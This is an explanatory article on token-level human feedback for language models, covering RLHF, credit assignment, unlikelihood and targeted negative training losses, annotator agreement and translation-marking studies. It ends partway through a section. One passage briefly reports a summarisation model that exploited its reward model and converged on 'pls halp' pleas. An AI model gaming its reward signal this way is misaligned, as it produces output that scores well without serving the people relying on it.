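# Token-Level Human Feedback for Language Models: Marking, Correcting and Steering Text Word by Word

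## How language models are usually judged and where a finer signal could attach

Token-level human feedback is information that a person gives about particular words in a language model's output, such as that a name is wrong, a phrase is good, or one word should replace another. Usually, a person instead reads a complete answer, or two answers side by side, and gives one verdict on the whole. Developers then train the model on many thousands of these verdicts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts feedback on single tokens among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less detail. He describes it as giving a richer learning signal but making data collection more complicated.

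### Tokens and prefixes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Her" usually takes one token, while a rarer word like "polonium" may take two or three. The model writes by extending a prefix, which is the prompt plus every token written so far. At each step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the prefix and repeats the process.

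In the sentence "Marie Curie discovered polonium with her husband Pierre," a decent model might give "Pierre" a probability of 0.9 and "Henri" 0.03 when the prefix ends at "husband". (The figures are invented, but the slip is plausible because Henri Becquerel shared the 1903 Nobel Prize with the Curies.) The software will occasionally pick "Henri". That word then becomes part of the prefix, so every later probability depends on it, and the model may well go on to describe Henri's laboratory. The ordinary procedure never goes back to replace a token, although the model can write a correction later in the text.

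The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these single steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that some of these next-token probabilities rise and others fall. Training on a verdict about a whole answer therefore also changes the probabilities of individual tokens, whether or not anyone has said which ones should change.

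### From a preference to a change in the model

Before anyone judges a model's answers, developers train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and then in a smaller set of good question-and-answer examples (instruction tuning). Both stages already provide a signal for each token, because the model learns to predict each one from the tokens before it. But this signal only teaches the model to imitate existing text and gives no feedback on text it generates itself.

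Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that opinion. Lambert treats OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe as the canonical one. After instruction tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, the developers sampled several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts and had people compare them. An annotator typically sees two answers and picks the better one. Some interfaces offer a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though the people who train on the data often reduce these ratings to a simple preference for A or B. Lambert says that collecting such data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

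The developers then fit a reward model to the preferences. This is normally a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard assumption, which goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

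Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win the comparison, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other wins about 88% of the time. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$ over all the pairs, which pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of the rejected ones.

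In the last stage, the language model writes new answers (InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalizes drifting too far from the starting model. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains that in the usual setup the final token receives the entire score and every earlier token receives zero. The drift penalty applies to each token, but it measures distance from the starting model rather than anyone's opinion of the words.

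A reward model's extra layer can produce a score at every token, but standard training doesn't make the scores before the last token meaningful. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested these earlier scores on seven base models. Ordinary reward models picked the preferred answer 84% to 94% of the time from their output at the last token, but only 48% to 60% of the time from their output halfway through each answer, where chance is 50%. Changing the training objective raised the halfway figure to 88.9% for the largest model, so the first half of an answer does contain information about which answer people prefer.

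Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. Since an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the label "better" or "worse" again applies to every token in the answer.

As of 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. Developers also use language models to label preference pairs, and they do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. The program is more reliable than a tired annotator, but it also usually gives a single verdict at the end of the response.

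### One wrong name, one low rating

Suppose the model writes a 300-token answer about Marie Curie in which everything is right except the name "Henri". An annotator notices the error and gives the answer 2 out of 5. The training algorithm receives the score but no record of the reason for it.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens caused a judgement. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, notes that some common algorithms don't attempt it. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the answer did than expected. "Marie", "discovered" and "Henri" therefore all get the same negative advantage. PPO, the older algorithm in most RLHF work, trains a second model to estimate how well the answer is going at each token, and Zhang reports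 that researchers still debate how good those estimates are.

Uniform blame can work because the model samples many answers. If it answers the Curie prompt eight times and writes "Henri" in two of the answers, "Marie" appears in both good and bad answers, so its rewards and penalties roughly cancel, while "Henri" appears only in bad ones. With enough samples, the blame falls mainly on the wrong token. Zhang calls the uniform treatment a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter outputs, but outputs have been getting longer. He gives about 500 tokens for an easy school mathematics problem and an average of roughly 23,000 for the DeepSeek-R1 model on the AIME 2025 competition. Agents that browse or write software over many turns routinely pass 100,000. Averaging can find one bad token in 300, but it is much less likely to find one in 100,000.

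A bad token can also be rewarded. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. The training method under study added up several rewards for each query. The other rewards outweighed the penalty for the mistake, so the whole query was rewarded, including the wrong column.

Credit does have an exact definition, which Zhang states as a comparison between two continuations. Hold the prefix $s$ fixed, let the model finish the answer after the actual token $a$, let it finish again after an alternative $a'$, and compare the average rewards $R$:

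$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a']$$

If answers that continue from "Henri" average 2 points and answers that continue from "Pierre" average 4, the credit of "Henri" against "Pierre" is −2. Against "Albert" it might be about zero, so the number means little unless we name the alternative. It also depends on how the model continues and on who or what scores the answers. Estimating it this way takes a lot of computation, because it requires several fresh continuations at each of 300 positions. A person who has read the answer can mark the bad word with one click, which is the main argument for token marks. However, the click records that person's opinion about where the fault lies and does not measure $\Delta$.

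### Marking, correcting and steering

A person can intervene in three ways, and each leaves behind a different kind of data.

The least demanding form of token-level feedback is marking a finished text. The annotator highlights "Henri" and labels it bad, perhaps with a reason such as "false". She doesn't need to know the right name, which makes the job quick but limits what a model can learn from it. Training that lowers the probability of "Henri" after "her husband" raises the total probability of the other words in the vocabulary, but the mark alone doesn't identify "Pierre" as the right one.

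A corrected version of a finished text (a post-edit) shows what the model should have written. If the corrector replaces "Henri" with "Pierre", a program can find the change by comparing the two versions. But the corrector has to know the right answer. Editors also change things that weren't wrong, and the comparison can't distinguish corrected errors from changes made for taste. A project can collect both marks and corrections. Wu and colleagues had workers highlight the errors in a model's answers and then rewrite each answer to remove them.

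Steering happens while the model is still writing. The person stops the model at "Henri", types "Pierre", and lets it continue from the changed prefix. The model then never writes the sentences about Henri's laboratory, which someone correcting the finished text would have to find one by one. But the person must be present during the writing and judge each word before seeing where it leads.

How much text one judgement covers is a separate choice. It can cover a token, a span (an unbroken run of tokens), a sentence or the whole text. People see words, not tokens, so a click on "polonium" may select three tokens at once. In one project, Wu and colleagues scored irrelevance, repetition and incoherence by parts of sentences, false or unverifiable facts by sentence, and missing information by whole answer. Missing information could hardly be scored any other way, because there is no token to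 highlight.

The signal can be used to repair the text at hand or to train the model. A translator who replaces a word wants this translation to be right, and her edit doesn't change the model unless somebody stores it and trains on it later. A crowd worker who marks errors for a training set will probably never see a better version of the text he marked. Repair should therefore be judged by whether the text improves or takes less effort to finish, and training by whether the model does better on prompts that nobody marked.

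### How far two people agree

Marks are useful for training only if they depend more on the text than on who made them. The standard check is to have two or more people mark the same texts independently and measure inter-annotator agreement.

The obvious measure is the share of cases in which they agree, and for token marks it is badly misleading. Suppose two annotators each mark 5 tokens as bad in a 100-token answer. If both had scattered their marks at random, they would still agree on about 90.5% of the tokens ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$), nearly all of them tokens that neither had marked. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two annotators, takes this into account:

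$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, however high the raw percentage, and negative for agreement below chance. If the annotators in the example share 3 of their 5 marks, they agree on 96 tokens out of 100, and kappa is about 0.58.

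Krippendorff's alpha has the same two reference points. It also handles more than two annotators, missing labels and graded ratings. With graded ratings, it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard data below 0.667. These cut-offs are conventions, and the right one depends on how serious a mistake would be.

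Zhang's survey illustrates how much raw agreement and kappa can differ. Two researchers independently answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 42 papers and agreed on 223 of the 252 answers, or 88.5%. Kappa for the individual questions ranged from 0.543 to 0.909.

A low agreement score doesn't show whether the annotators were careless, the instructions were vague, or sensible people differ on the question. Annotators can also agree perfectly and be wrong, as when two people both believe that Marie Curie's husband was called Henri.

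Annotators who mark spans can also agree about a fault but disagree about where it begins and ends. For example, one may highlight "Henri" and another "her husband Henri" to mark the same false fact. If those spans count as one token and three tokens in a 100-token answer, kappa over the tokens is about 0.49, even though the annotators agree completely about which sentence contains the false fact. Wu and colleagues found this pattern when two workers annotated each of 300 examples. Exact agreement on span boundaries was low, but agreement on whether a given sentence contained a factual error was reasonably high. Their factual reward model therefore scores sentences, even though the workers had highlighted spans.

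## The 2020 proposal to mark bad tokens instead of rating whole texts

In September 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early demonstration of RLHF on text. They used it to train models that write summaries. OpenAI's web page on the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that people rated a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries of news articles above human-written ones, after controlling for length.

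In a long commentary on the paper that year, a blogger accepted that the method worked but asked which parts were necessary. Stiennon and colleagues had justified reinforcement learning by pointing to faults in ordinary training on human-written examples. This training treats making up a fact the same as choosing a different synonym. It also teaches the model to copy bad examples along with good ones, and its benefits can fade once the model continues from its own words instead of a person's.

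The blogger agreed that these were faults but didn't see why they called for reinforcement learning. Low-quality human data also affects comparisons, and any method that trains on the model's own output can address the last fault. A person could mark made-up facts directly in the text.

According to the commentary, OpenAI's approach makes the most sense if people can't judge the quality of individual tokens. If they can, RLHF is oddly indirect because it has them judge whole texts instead. The commentary suggested two interfaces for giving feedback on tokens directly. In one, the annotator selects the mistaken tokens in a finished text. In the other, a user watches the tokens as they are generated and guides the sampling when it goes wrong.

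An obvious objection is that people care about the structure of a whole text, and a model trained one token at a time won't learn to plan it. The blogger answered that GPT-2 and GPT-3 already wrote strikingly good text after only next-token training. I think that answer is only half convincing, because even if a model can write well, people may not be able to say which token spoiled a badly organized summary. A later section takes up that problem.

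The paper's comparisons couldn't settle the question. Its supervised baselines were trained on summaries by Reddit users, while the reinforcement learning model was trained on the preferences of OpenAI's labelers, and apparently the same labelers judged the results. The blogger wanted to see a supervised model that was also trained on the labelers' annotations.

### One unwanted word after one prefix

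The clearest example came up in the comments under the post. An annotator working to improve a model for nonfiction writing reads "Paris, the capital of Canada". She wants "Canada" to be less probable after a prefix ending in "Paris, the capital of". She doesn't object to "Canada" after "Ottawa, the capital of", and she may like the rest of the paragraph. The model already computes the number she wants to change, which is the probability of one token after one prefix.

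A whole-text rating doesn't record that wish, so training has to infer it through credit assignment. The blogger described this as compressing a preference and hoping that the models will decompress it later. A choice between two texts carries at most 1 bit of information, while picking out one token from 300 carries up to $\log_2 300 \approx 8.2$ bits. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of marks, because a pretrained reward model has probably already learned that Paris is in France and doesn't need that information from annotators.

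Changing "Paris" to "Ottawa" would also make the sentence true, but the annotator should mark "Canada" because the model writes from left to right, and "Paris" was acceptable when the model wrote it. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) define a token as bad if the text up to and including it is no longer acceptable. An annotator who reads "her husband Pierre Becquerel" should therefore mark only "Becquerel", because "Pierre" could still have led to "Curie". People who highlight errors tend to mark the whole name. For simplicity, Zhang and colleagues themselves treated every token in an unwanted phrase as bad, including the first.

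### A reader's objection

One reader asked whether the scheme would still need a learned model to convert opinions about tokens into probabilities, or whether the blogger had in mind a fixed formula that converts marks directly into something a training algorithm can use. If it needed a learned model, the reader thought it sounded like OpenAI's design with a horizon of one step, where the horizon is the number of steps over which an algorithm has to assign credit.

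The blogger meant the fixed formula. The finished model will still sample one token at a time. People can often point to a place in the text and say whether a token's probability there should be higher or lower, so their preferences are already in the form that language model training uses. The blogger conceded that this doesn't determine a unique loss. The most obvious loss would raise the likelihood of tokens marked good and lower that of tokens marked bad, but similar losses might train better. Some versions would indeed look like reinforcement learning with a horizon of one, with the annotator's marks as rewards and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

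The reader replied that the only remaining difference was the horizon, which is the length of the text in OpenAI's setup and one step in the blogger's. The blogger disagreed, because OpenAI's setup gives its only reward after the last token. With a one-step horizon and no other change, training would affect only the model's choice of the last token, which would get the credit or blame for the whole summary. The reader agreed that a one-step horizon makes sense only when there are rewards along the way. The scheme can therefore fairly be called one-step reinforcement learning, provided that somebody supplies a reward at each token.

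Training a model to predict the marks is still useful in practice, because annotators mark only a fixed batch of texts and the language model writes different ones after some training. A learned marker can label those too, as the reward models of Wu and colleagues did, but the language model can then exploit the marker's mistakes. OpenAI's summarization paper shows this happening with whole-text scores. When the researchers optimized hard against the reward model without a drift penalty, the summaries converged on a rude plea for advice ending in "pls halp".

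### The simplest loss and its defect

Write $p_t$ for the probability that the model gives to the token at position $t$ after its prefix. The loss that the blogger called most obvious is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{signed}} = -\sum_{t \in \text{good}} \log p_t + \sum_{t \in \text{bad}} \log p_t$$

The first sum is ordinary next-token training. The second is the same thing with its sign flipped, and it causes trouble.

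A language model doesn't produce probabilities directly. It first produces a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits $z$ into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For a bad token with probability $p$ and logit $z$, the derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

Training pushes the logit down in proportion to this number. The push is therefore weak when the bad token is likely and grows stronger as the token becomes rare, which is the opposite of what is needed. The loss also has no minimum, so training keeps pushing however rare the token becomes. Reducing the probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by about 4.6, the same amount as reducing it from 1 to 0.01.

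The unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1 - p)$, avoids this. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

so the push fades as the token disappears.

| Probability of the bad token | Push under the signed loss ($1 - p$) | Push under the unlikelihood loss ($p$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At $p = 0.01$, the signed loss has a gradient 99 times as large as that of the unlikelihood loss, even though the model has almost stopped writing the token. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prefix, such large updates can also change text that nobody marked as bad.

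The defect comes partly from reusing old marks. If the model wrote fresh text at every step and someone marked it immediately, the bad token would appear only a fraction $p$ of the time. The average push would then be $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. In true one-step reinforcement learning, the push therefore weakens automatically as the token becomes rare. With a stored batch of marks, "Canada" appears in every pass through the data, however rarely the current model would write it.

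### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues had already introduced the better-behaved loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop language models from repeating themselves. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles without this loss and had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable word. In these continuations, 44.2% of the four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

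This experiment used automatic rules, not people, to mark the bad words. In the first version, the negative examples at each position were all the words that had already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. The training loss added the unlikelihood penalty on those words to the usual loss on the correct one. This cut the duplicates to 28.3%. In the second version, the model wrote its own continuations, and a program flagged every word that belonged to a repeated sequence. After 1,500 updates of this kind, the duplicates fell to 5.8% for the model already trained with the first method and to 13.7% for the ordinary model.

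That last figure is encouraging for the proposal, since a short round of penalties on the model's own mistakes did more than penalties throughout training on human text. The model's ability to predict human text was barely affected. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, rose from 25.64 to 26.72 with both methods and fell to 25.42 with the second alone.

In Welleck and colleagues' tests, crowd workers also preferred continuations from the model with both kinds of training over the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons. With the first kind alone, the figure was 57%, which was not statistically significant. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary model using nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the most probable words and so repeats itself less. Crowd workers preferred the model with both kinds of training in 59% of those comparisons, which was also not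 statistically significant, though a small group of language researchers preferred it in 83%.

Repetition is unusually easy to detect because a program can find it by looking at the earlier words. A factual error such as the wrong capital city is harder to detect, and merely marking it as bad does not supply the correct next word, which Welleck and colleagues had in their first version.

### Where the probability goes

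Neither loss controls where the probability taken from "Canada" goes. Both raise the logits of all the other tokens, good or bad, in proportion to their current probabilities, and both are lowest when the bad token's probability is zero. A model that always continued "Paris, the capital of" with "bananas" would have an unlikelihood loss of zero at that position.

Zhang and colleagues address this with Targeted Negative Training (TNT), which gives the model a complete target at each position. For a token $b$ marked bad, the target is the original model's distribution $p^o$ with $b$ removed and the rest scaled up to sum to 1:

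$$p^{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{p^o(x)}{1 - p^o(b)} \quad \text{for } x \neq b, \qquad p^{\text{new}}(b) = 0$$

Suppose the original model gave "France" 0.60, "Canada" 0.20, "fashion" 0.12 and "Belgium" 0.08. Marking "Canada" sets the target to 0.75 for "France", 0.15 for "fashion" and 0.10 for "Belgium". Of all the distributions that never produce "Canada", this one is closest to the original, as measured by reverse KL divergence. At unmarked positions, the target is the original distribution. Training then moves the current model closer to these targets.

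When TNT uses cross-entropy to measure the gap, its first gradient on the logits at a marked position is identical to the unlikelihood gradient. Later gradients differ because TNT keeps comparing the model with the original and pulls "France" and "fashion" back toward their old ratio of five to one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the losses on T5, a small model with 220 million parameters. In one task, it summarized news articles, and an automatic check found made-up content in 21.3% of the summaries. In the other, it replied to online comments, and a classifier found toxic words in 8.2% of the replies. The same check and classifier also marked the tokens for training. The table compares updates that cut the unwanted output by at least 75%. BLEU measures overlap with the original model's outputs, where 100 means no change. The last two columns count obvious garbling. Both older losses also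 used ordinary next-token training on every unmarked token, and each TNT row shows one of several variants.

| Task and loss | Unwanted output | BLEU | Word repeats | Stray "??" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, original model | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Summaries, signed loss | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Summaries, unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Summaries, TNT | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |
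| Replies, original model | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Replies, signed loss | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
| Replies, unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Replies, TNT | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

The signed loss did about as badly as the algebra suggests. It removed the unwanted output but changed nearly everything else and filled the summaries with repeated words. Unlikelihood changed less but scattered question marks through the text, presumably because the probability taken from the unwanted tokens had to go to other tokens. TNT was clearly better for toxic replies. For summaries, it matched unlikelihood on similarity and was better only in that it produced less garbling. On a larger, billion-parameter model, TNT gave the better trade-off between similarity and fewer made-up facts until about half of those facts were removed. Beyond that point, the older losses kept more of the original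 text but produced much more garbling.

The two older losses worked only if the model also trained on unmarked tokens. When Zhang and colleagues dropped that part, the model produced pure gibberish after a few steps. Unmarked tokens therefore have to count as acceptable, which is a safer assumption when a program checks every word than when a person, who may miss something, places the marks. The toxicity classifier that placed the marks also judged the outcome, and it wasn't very accurate (its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was about 66 out of 100). The experiment compares the losses fairly, but it doesn't measure how much less toxic a human reader would find the replies. Later sections describe what happened when other researchers used such losses with marks from people.

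Zhang and colleagues sensibly point out that an annotator generally has to find a made-up fact before she can label a summary as containing one, and finding it is most of the work of marking it.

The Paris example shows TNT's weakness: "Belgium" rose from 0.08 to 0.10, along with "France", because nobody had marked it. The blogger's second interface would help. A user who rejects "Canada" while the model is writing and picks "France" supplies a bad token and a good one for the same prefix, so training can move probability to the right word. With marks alone, the annotator has to wait until the model writes "Belgium" and mark that too. Removing "Canada" and then "Belgium" gives the same target as removing them in the opposite order.

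## Translators who click on wrong words

Programs placed the marks in the unlikelihood and TNT experiments. Machine translation is a good setting for testing human marks because a translation error is often in a particular word. Companies already pay people to correct machine translations, so researchers can compare marking errors with correcting them.

### A simulation with perfect marks

*Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov, 2018) proposes that people who read machine translations on shopping sites highlight the correct parts of a translation instead of giving it a star rating. Star ratings from these users had proved too noisy to improve a model. The users usually don't know the source language, but they can spot a phrase that makes no sense beside the product photo.

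They knew of no public data of this kind, so they used a program to simulate the user. It compared each machine translation with a human translation of the same sentence (the reference) and marked the longest run of words the two shared. Marked words got a weight of 1 in training and all others a weight of 0. Training therefore reinforced only the marked words, although the unmarked words stayed in the prefix as context for predicting later ones.

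The usual score in this field is BLEU, which here measures overlap with the reference instead of an original model's output:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $B$ is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Researchers compute the score over a whole test set.

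The models were trained first on general text, then on their own translations of new material, about 800,000 sentences from German into English and 1.5 million from English into Spanish.

| Feedback on the model's own translations | German–English BLEU | English–Spanish BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| None (all words count equally) | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| One verdict per sentence | 31.6 | 36.2 |
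| Marked phrases | 32.3 | 38.8 |

Training on marked phrases beat training on sentence-level judgments by 0.7 and 2.6 points. For example, the German word "vorüber" can mean "over", but the original model had translated it that way in only three of nine cases. With the marks, the model received rewards for those three. It then correctly translated a sentence saying that the crisis was over, while the model trained without feedback wrote that the crisis was "above all".

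Petrushkov and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors into the marks. In the Spanish experiment, leaving out a quarter of the marked words did not lower the score, but moving 10% of the marks to incorrect words lowered it by 0.7 points, and moving 25% lowered it by 1.6. When half the marks were wrong, the score fell to 35.6, the same as with no feedback. Users who miss some correct words therefore do much less harm than users who mark incorrect words as correct.

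These conditions favour marks because the program had access to a reference, and BLEU gives higher scores to text that resembles references. A real user has no reference and may accept good words that a reference doesn't contain.

### What marking and correcting cost

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) replaced the program with people in *Correct Me If You Can*, which they describe as the first user study of learning from error marks. They recruited ten native German speakers with advanced English. Eight studied translation or interpreting, and two studied computational linguistics. Each received €100 for two to four and a half hours of work.

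The annotators saw English sentences from TED talks, each with a German machine translation. In marking mode, they clicked on the wrong words or dragged across them. In correcting mode, they rewrote the translation by deleting, inserting and replacing text. In a third mode, they chose between marking and correcting for each sentence. Each annotator annotated 100 sentences in each mode, plus 15 sentences that were repeated after each mode to test consistency. The sentences appeared in the order of the talk, but the annotators had no video or full transcript and weren't allowed to use dictionaries.

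Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it and required about 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. In a statistical model that accounted for annotator, talk and sentence length, correcting took 42 seconds longer on average. The claim in the paper's conclusion that marking takes several orders of magnitude less effort is exaggerated, since the measured savings are a factor of 5 in time and 20 in clicks and keystrokes. All ten annotators corrected first and marked afterwards, so practice may have helped them mark a little faster, but it's unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

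Although marking was faster, 60% of the annotators said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, but they marked 61.9% of the sentences when they were free to choose. The rule they most often described was to correct a sentence when it needed an insertion or a new word order, and to mark it when individual words were wrong, because marking spared them finding a replacement. As a group, they didn't apply any rule consistently. Their agreement on which mode to choose for repeated sentences was −0.008, about what chance would give.

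### Over-editing and words that aren't there

Annotators left 26.2% of the sentences untouched in marking mode but only 0.29% (3 of 1,035) in correcting mode. They also corrected more than twice as many words as they marked. The translations in both modes came from the same model and were of similar quality by automatic measures, so the difference comes mainly from the task.

Kreutzer and colleagues blame over-editing, which means changing a translation that was already adequate and fluent. The model translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald". The only real mistake is "dicker", which describes a thick book or a fat person. The right word for a dense forest is "dichter". The corrector fixed that word but also replaced "Es war" with "Es handelte sich um", a wordier way to say the same thing. A model trained on the corrected sentence learns both changes. Someone who can only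 click on wrong words has less opportunity to impose a personal style.

Correctors also missed errors that read smoothly. In one talk, the speaker mentioned software called "cadnano", the model wrote "Caboano", and the invented name remained after correction.

However, some of the 26.2% probably had errors that nobody could mark. The model translated "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife" without "ordinarily", so there was no word to click on. Words in the wrong order were also hard to mark, and the annotators asked for a way to mark missing text and passages that needed reordering. *SiniticMTError* (2025), a later dataset of translation errors in Chinese languages, combines the two methods to handle omissions. The annotator types the missing text into a correction box, highlights it there and labels it as an omission. This works, but it loses some of the advantage of marking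 because the annotator has to write the missing words.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

To compare the two modes on one scale, Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each annotation to the share of the sentence's words that the person marked or changed. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha for these shares.

| Mode | Agreement between annotators | Agreement of annotators with themselves |
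| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking | 0.201 | 0.522 |
| Correcting | 0.542 | 0.820 |
| Free choice | 0.473 | 0.775 |

An alpha of 0.201 is far below even the lower conventional cut-off of 0.667. Much of the disagreement between annotators arises because they were inconsistent with themselves. When they marked the same sentence again, they often marked a different amount of it. Mean self-agreement was 0.522, but it varied widely across annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.284.

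The measure doesn't show whether people agreed about *which* words were wrong. If two annotators each mark one word in a ten-word sentence, they count as agreeing perfectly, even if one marks the subject and the other the verb. The figure also drops when annotators mark the same error but disagree about where it begins and ends. So the figure of 0.201 is evidence against marks as a measure of how good a sentence is, but it is little evidence about how well they locate errors, which is supposed to be their advantage.

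### Training on the marks

Kreutzer and colleagues took a translation model trained on 5.9 million general sentence pairs and trained it further on the annotated TED sentences. They trained on the corrected text in the ordinary way. For marks, they used the signed loss of the 2020 proposal, with a weight of +0.5 for each unmarked token and −0.5 for each marked one. This loss tends to keep lowering the probability of tokens that are already rare, but that evidently did no great harm here, perhaps because the training was short and most words in a typical sentence were probably unmarked.

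They tested the models on 1,043 other sentences from the same talks. The table also gives TER, the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, divided by the reference's length. A lower TER is better.

| Training data | BLEU | TER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| 1,035 corrected sentences | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 |
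| 1,042 marked sentences, weights +0.5 and −0.5 | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| The same marks, weights 1 and 0 | 24.4 | 57.5 |
| Random marks | 24.1 | 58.1 |
| Corrections reduced to one score per sentence | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Marks reduced to one score per sentence | 24.5 | 57.6 |

Marks and corrections did equally well for the same number of sentences, but it is fairer to compare them for the same amount of work. One fifth of the corrections took about as long to collect as all the marks, and they raised BLEU by only 0.2 points, compared with 0.7 for the marks. This is the study's best evidence for marking. When the researchers varied the amount of data, marks became more efficient after roughly 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of annotation. Petrushkov and colleagues had ignored marked words, but penalizing them worked slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant.

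All these gains are small. Three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from each trained model with the original model's, excluding identical pairs. They preferred the model trained on marks in 43.0% of cases and the original model in 36.4%, with the rest tied. For the model trained on corrections, the figures were 49.1% and 34.7%.

### Does it matter which words they clicked?

The last row of the table casts doubt on the value of token marks. For this row, Kreutzer and colleagues ignored where the marks were and gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on how many of its words an annotator had marked. The printed formula uses the share of marked words, which would reward the worst sentences most, so presumably they used the share left unmarked. BLEU fell from 24.6 to 24.5. If one number per sentence works that well, annotators could perhaps rate whole sentences instead of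 marking words.

The score of 24.1 for random marks is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, because the experiment didn't test location alone. The program marked each word with a probability of one half, regardless of how good the sentence was. The marks therefore no longer showed which sentences were bad, and they probably penalized many more words than people had. A cleaner control would have kept the number of marks in each sentence and shuffled their positions.

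Kreutzer and colleagues also don't report a control in which the model trains on its own translations without feedback. In the simulation by Petrushkov and colleagues, that training alone improved a model by 0.8 or 2.9 points. Some of the gain in every row that uses the model's own translations may therefore not come from the annotators' feedback.

Location may still be useful, because the experiment was probably too small to detect the value of the extra information in either marks or corrections. Reducing the *corrections* to one score per sentence did not worsen the results at all, even though a corrected sentence obviously contains more information than the share of its words that changed. The experiment had about 1,000 training sentences, whereas Petrushkov and colleagues had roughly 800 to 1,400 times as many when they found that phrase marks beat sentence verdicts. Single sentences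 are also the easiest case for a sentence score, because only a few words could be responsible for a low score. Location should matter more in an answer of several hundred words.

Scoring against references makes small differences even harder to see. A good German version of the forest sentence is "Es war ein dichter Wald", but only three of its five words appear in the reference, which places the forest *on the island*, a detail from elsewhere in the talk. Even the annotators' own corrections scored just 2.1 BLEU points above the original machine translations. A model that learned to translate as they did could hardly gain much more than that, so the 0.7 points from marks may be a larger improvement than it looks.

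### Marks that go into a prompt

A language model can also use marks without being trained on them. Someone marks the errors in a translation, a program puts the marked text into the model's prompt, and the model writes a new version. This repairs only that translation, so each new translation needs its own marks.

In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) tried this on English software documentation. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model translated 1,500 passages into German. Three professional translators with expertise in computing then clicked on the tokens they would change or delete. They were instructed to mark as few tokens as possible, and to record word-order errors by marking any word that belonged elsewhere in the sentence.

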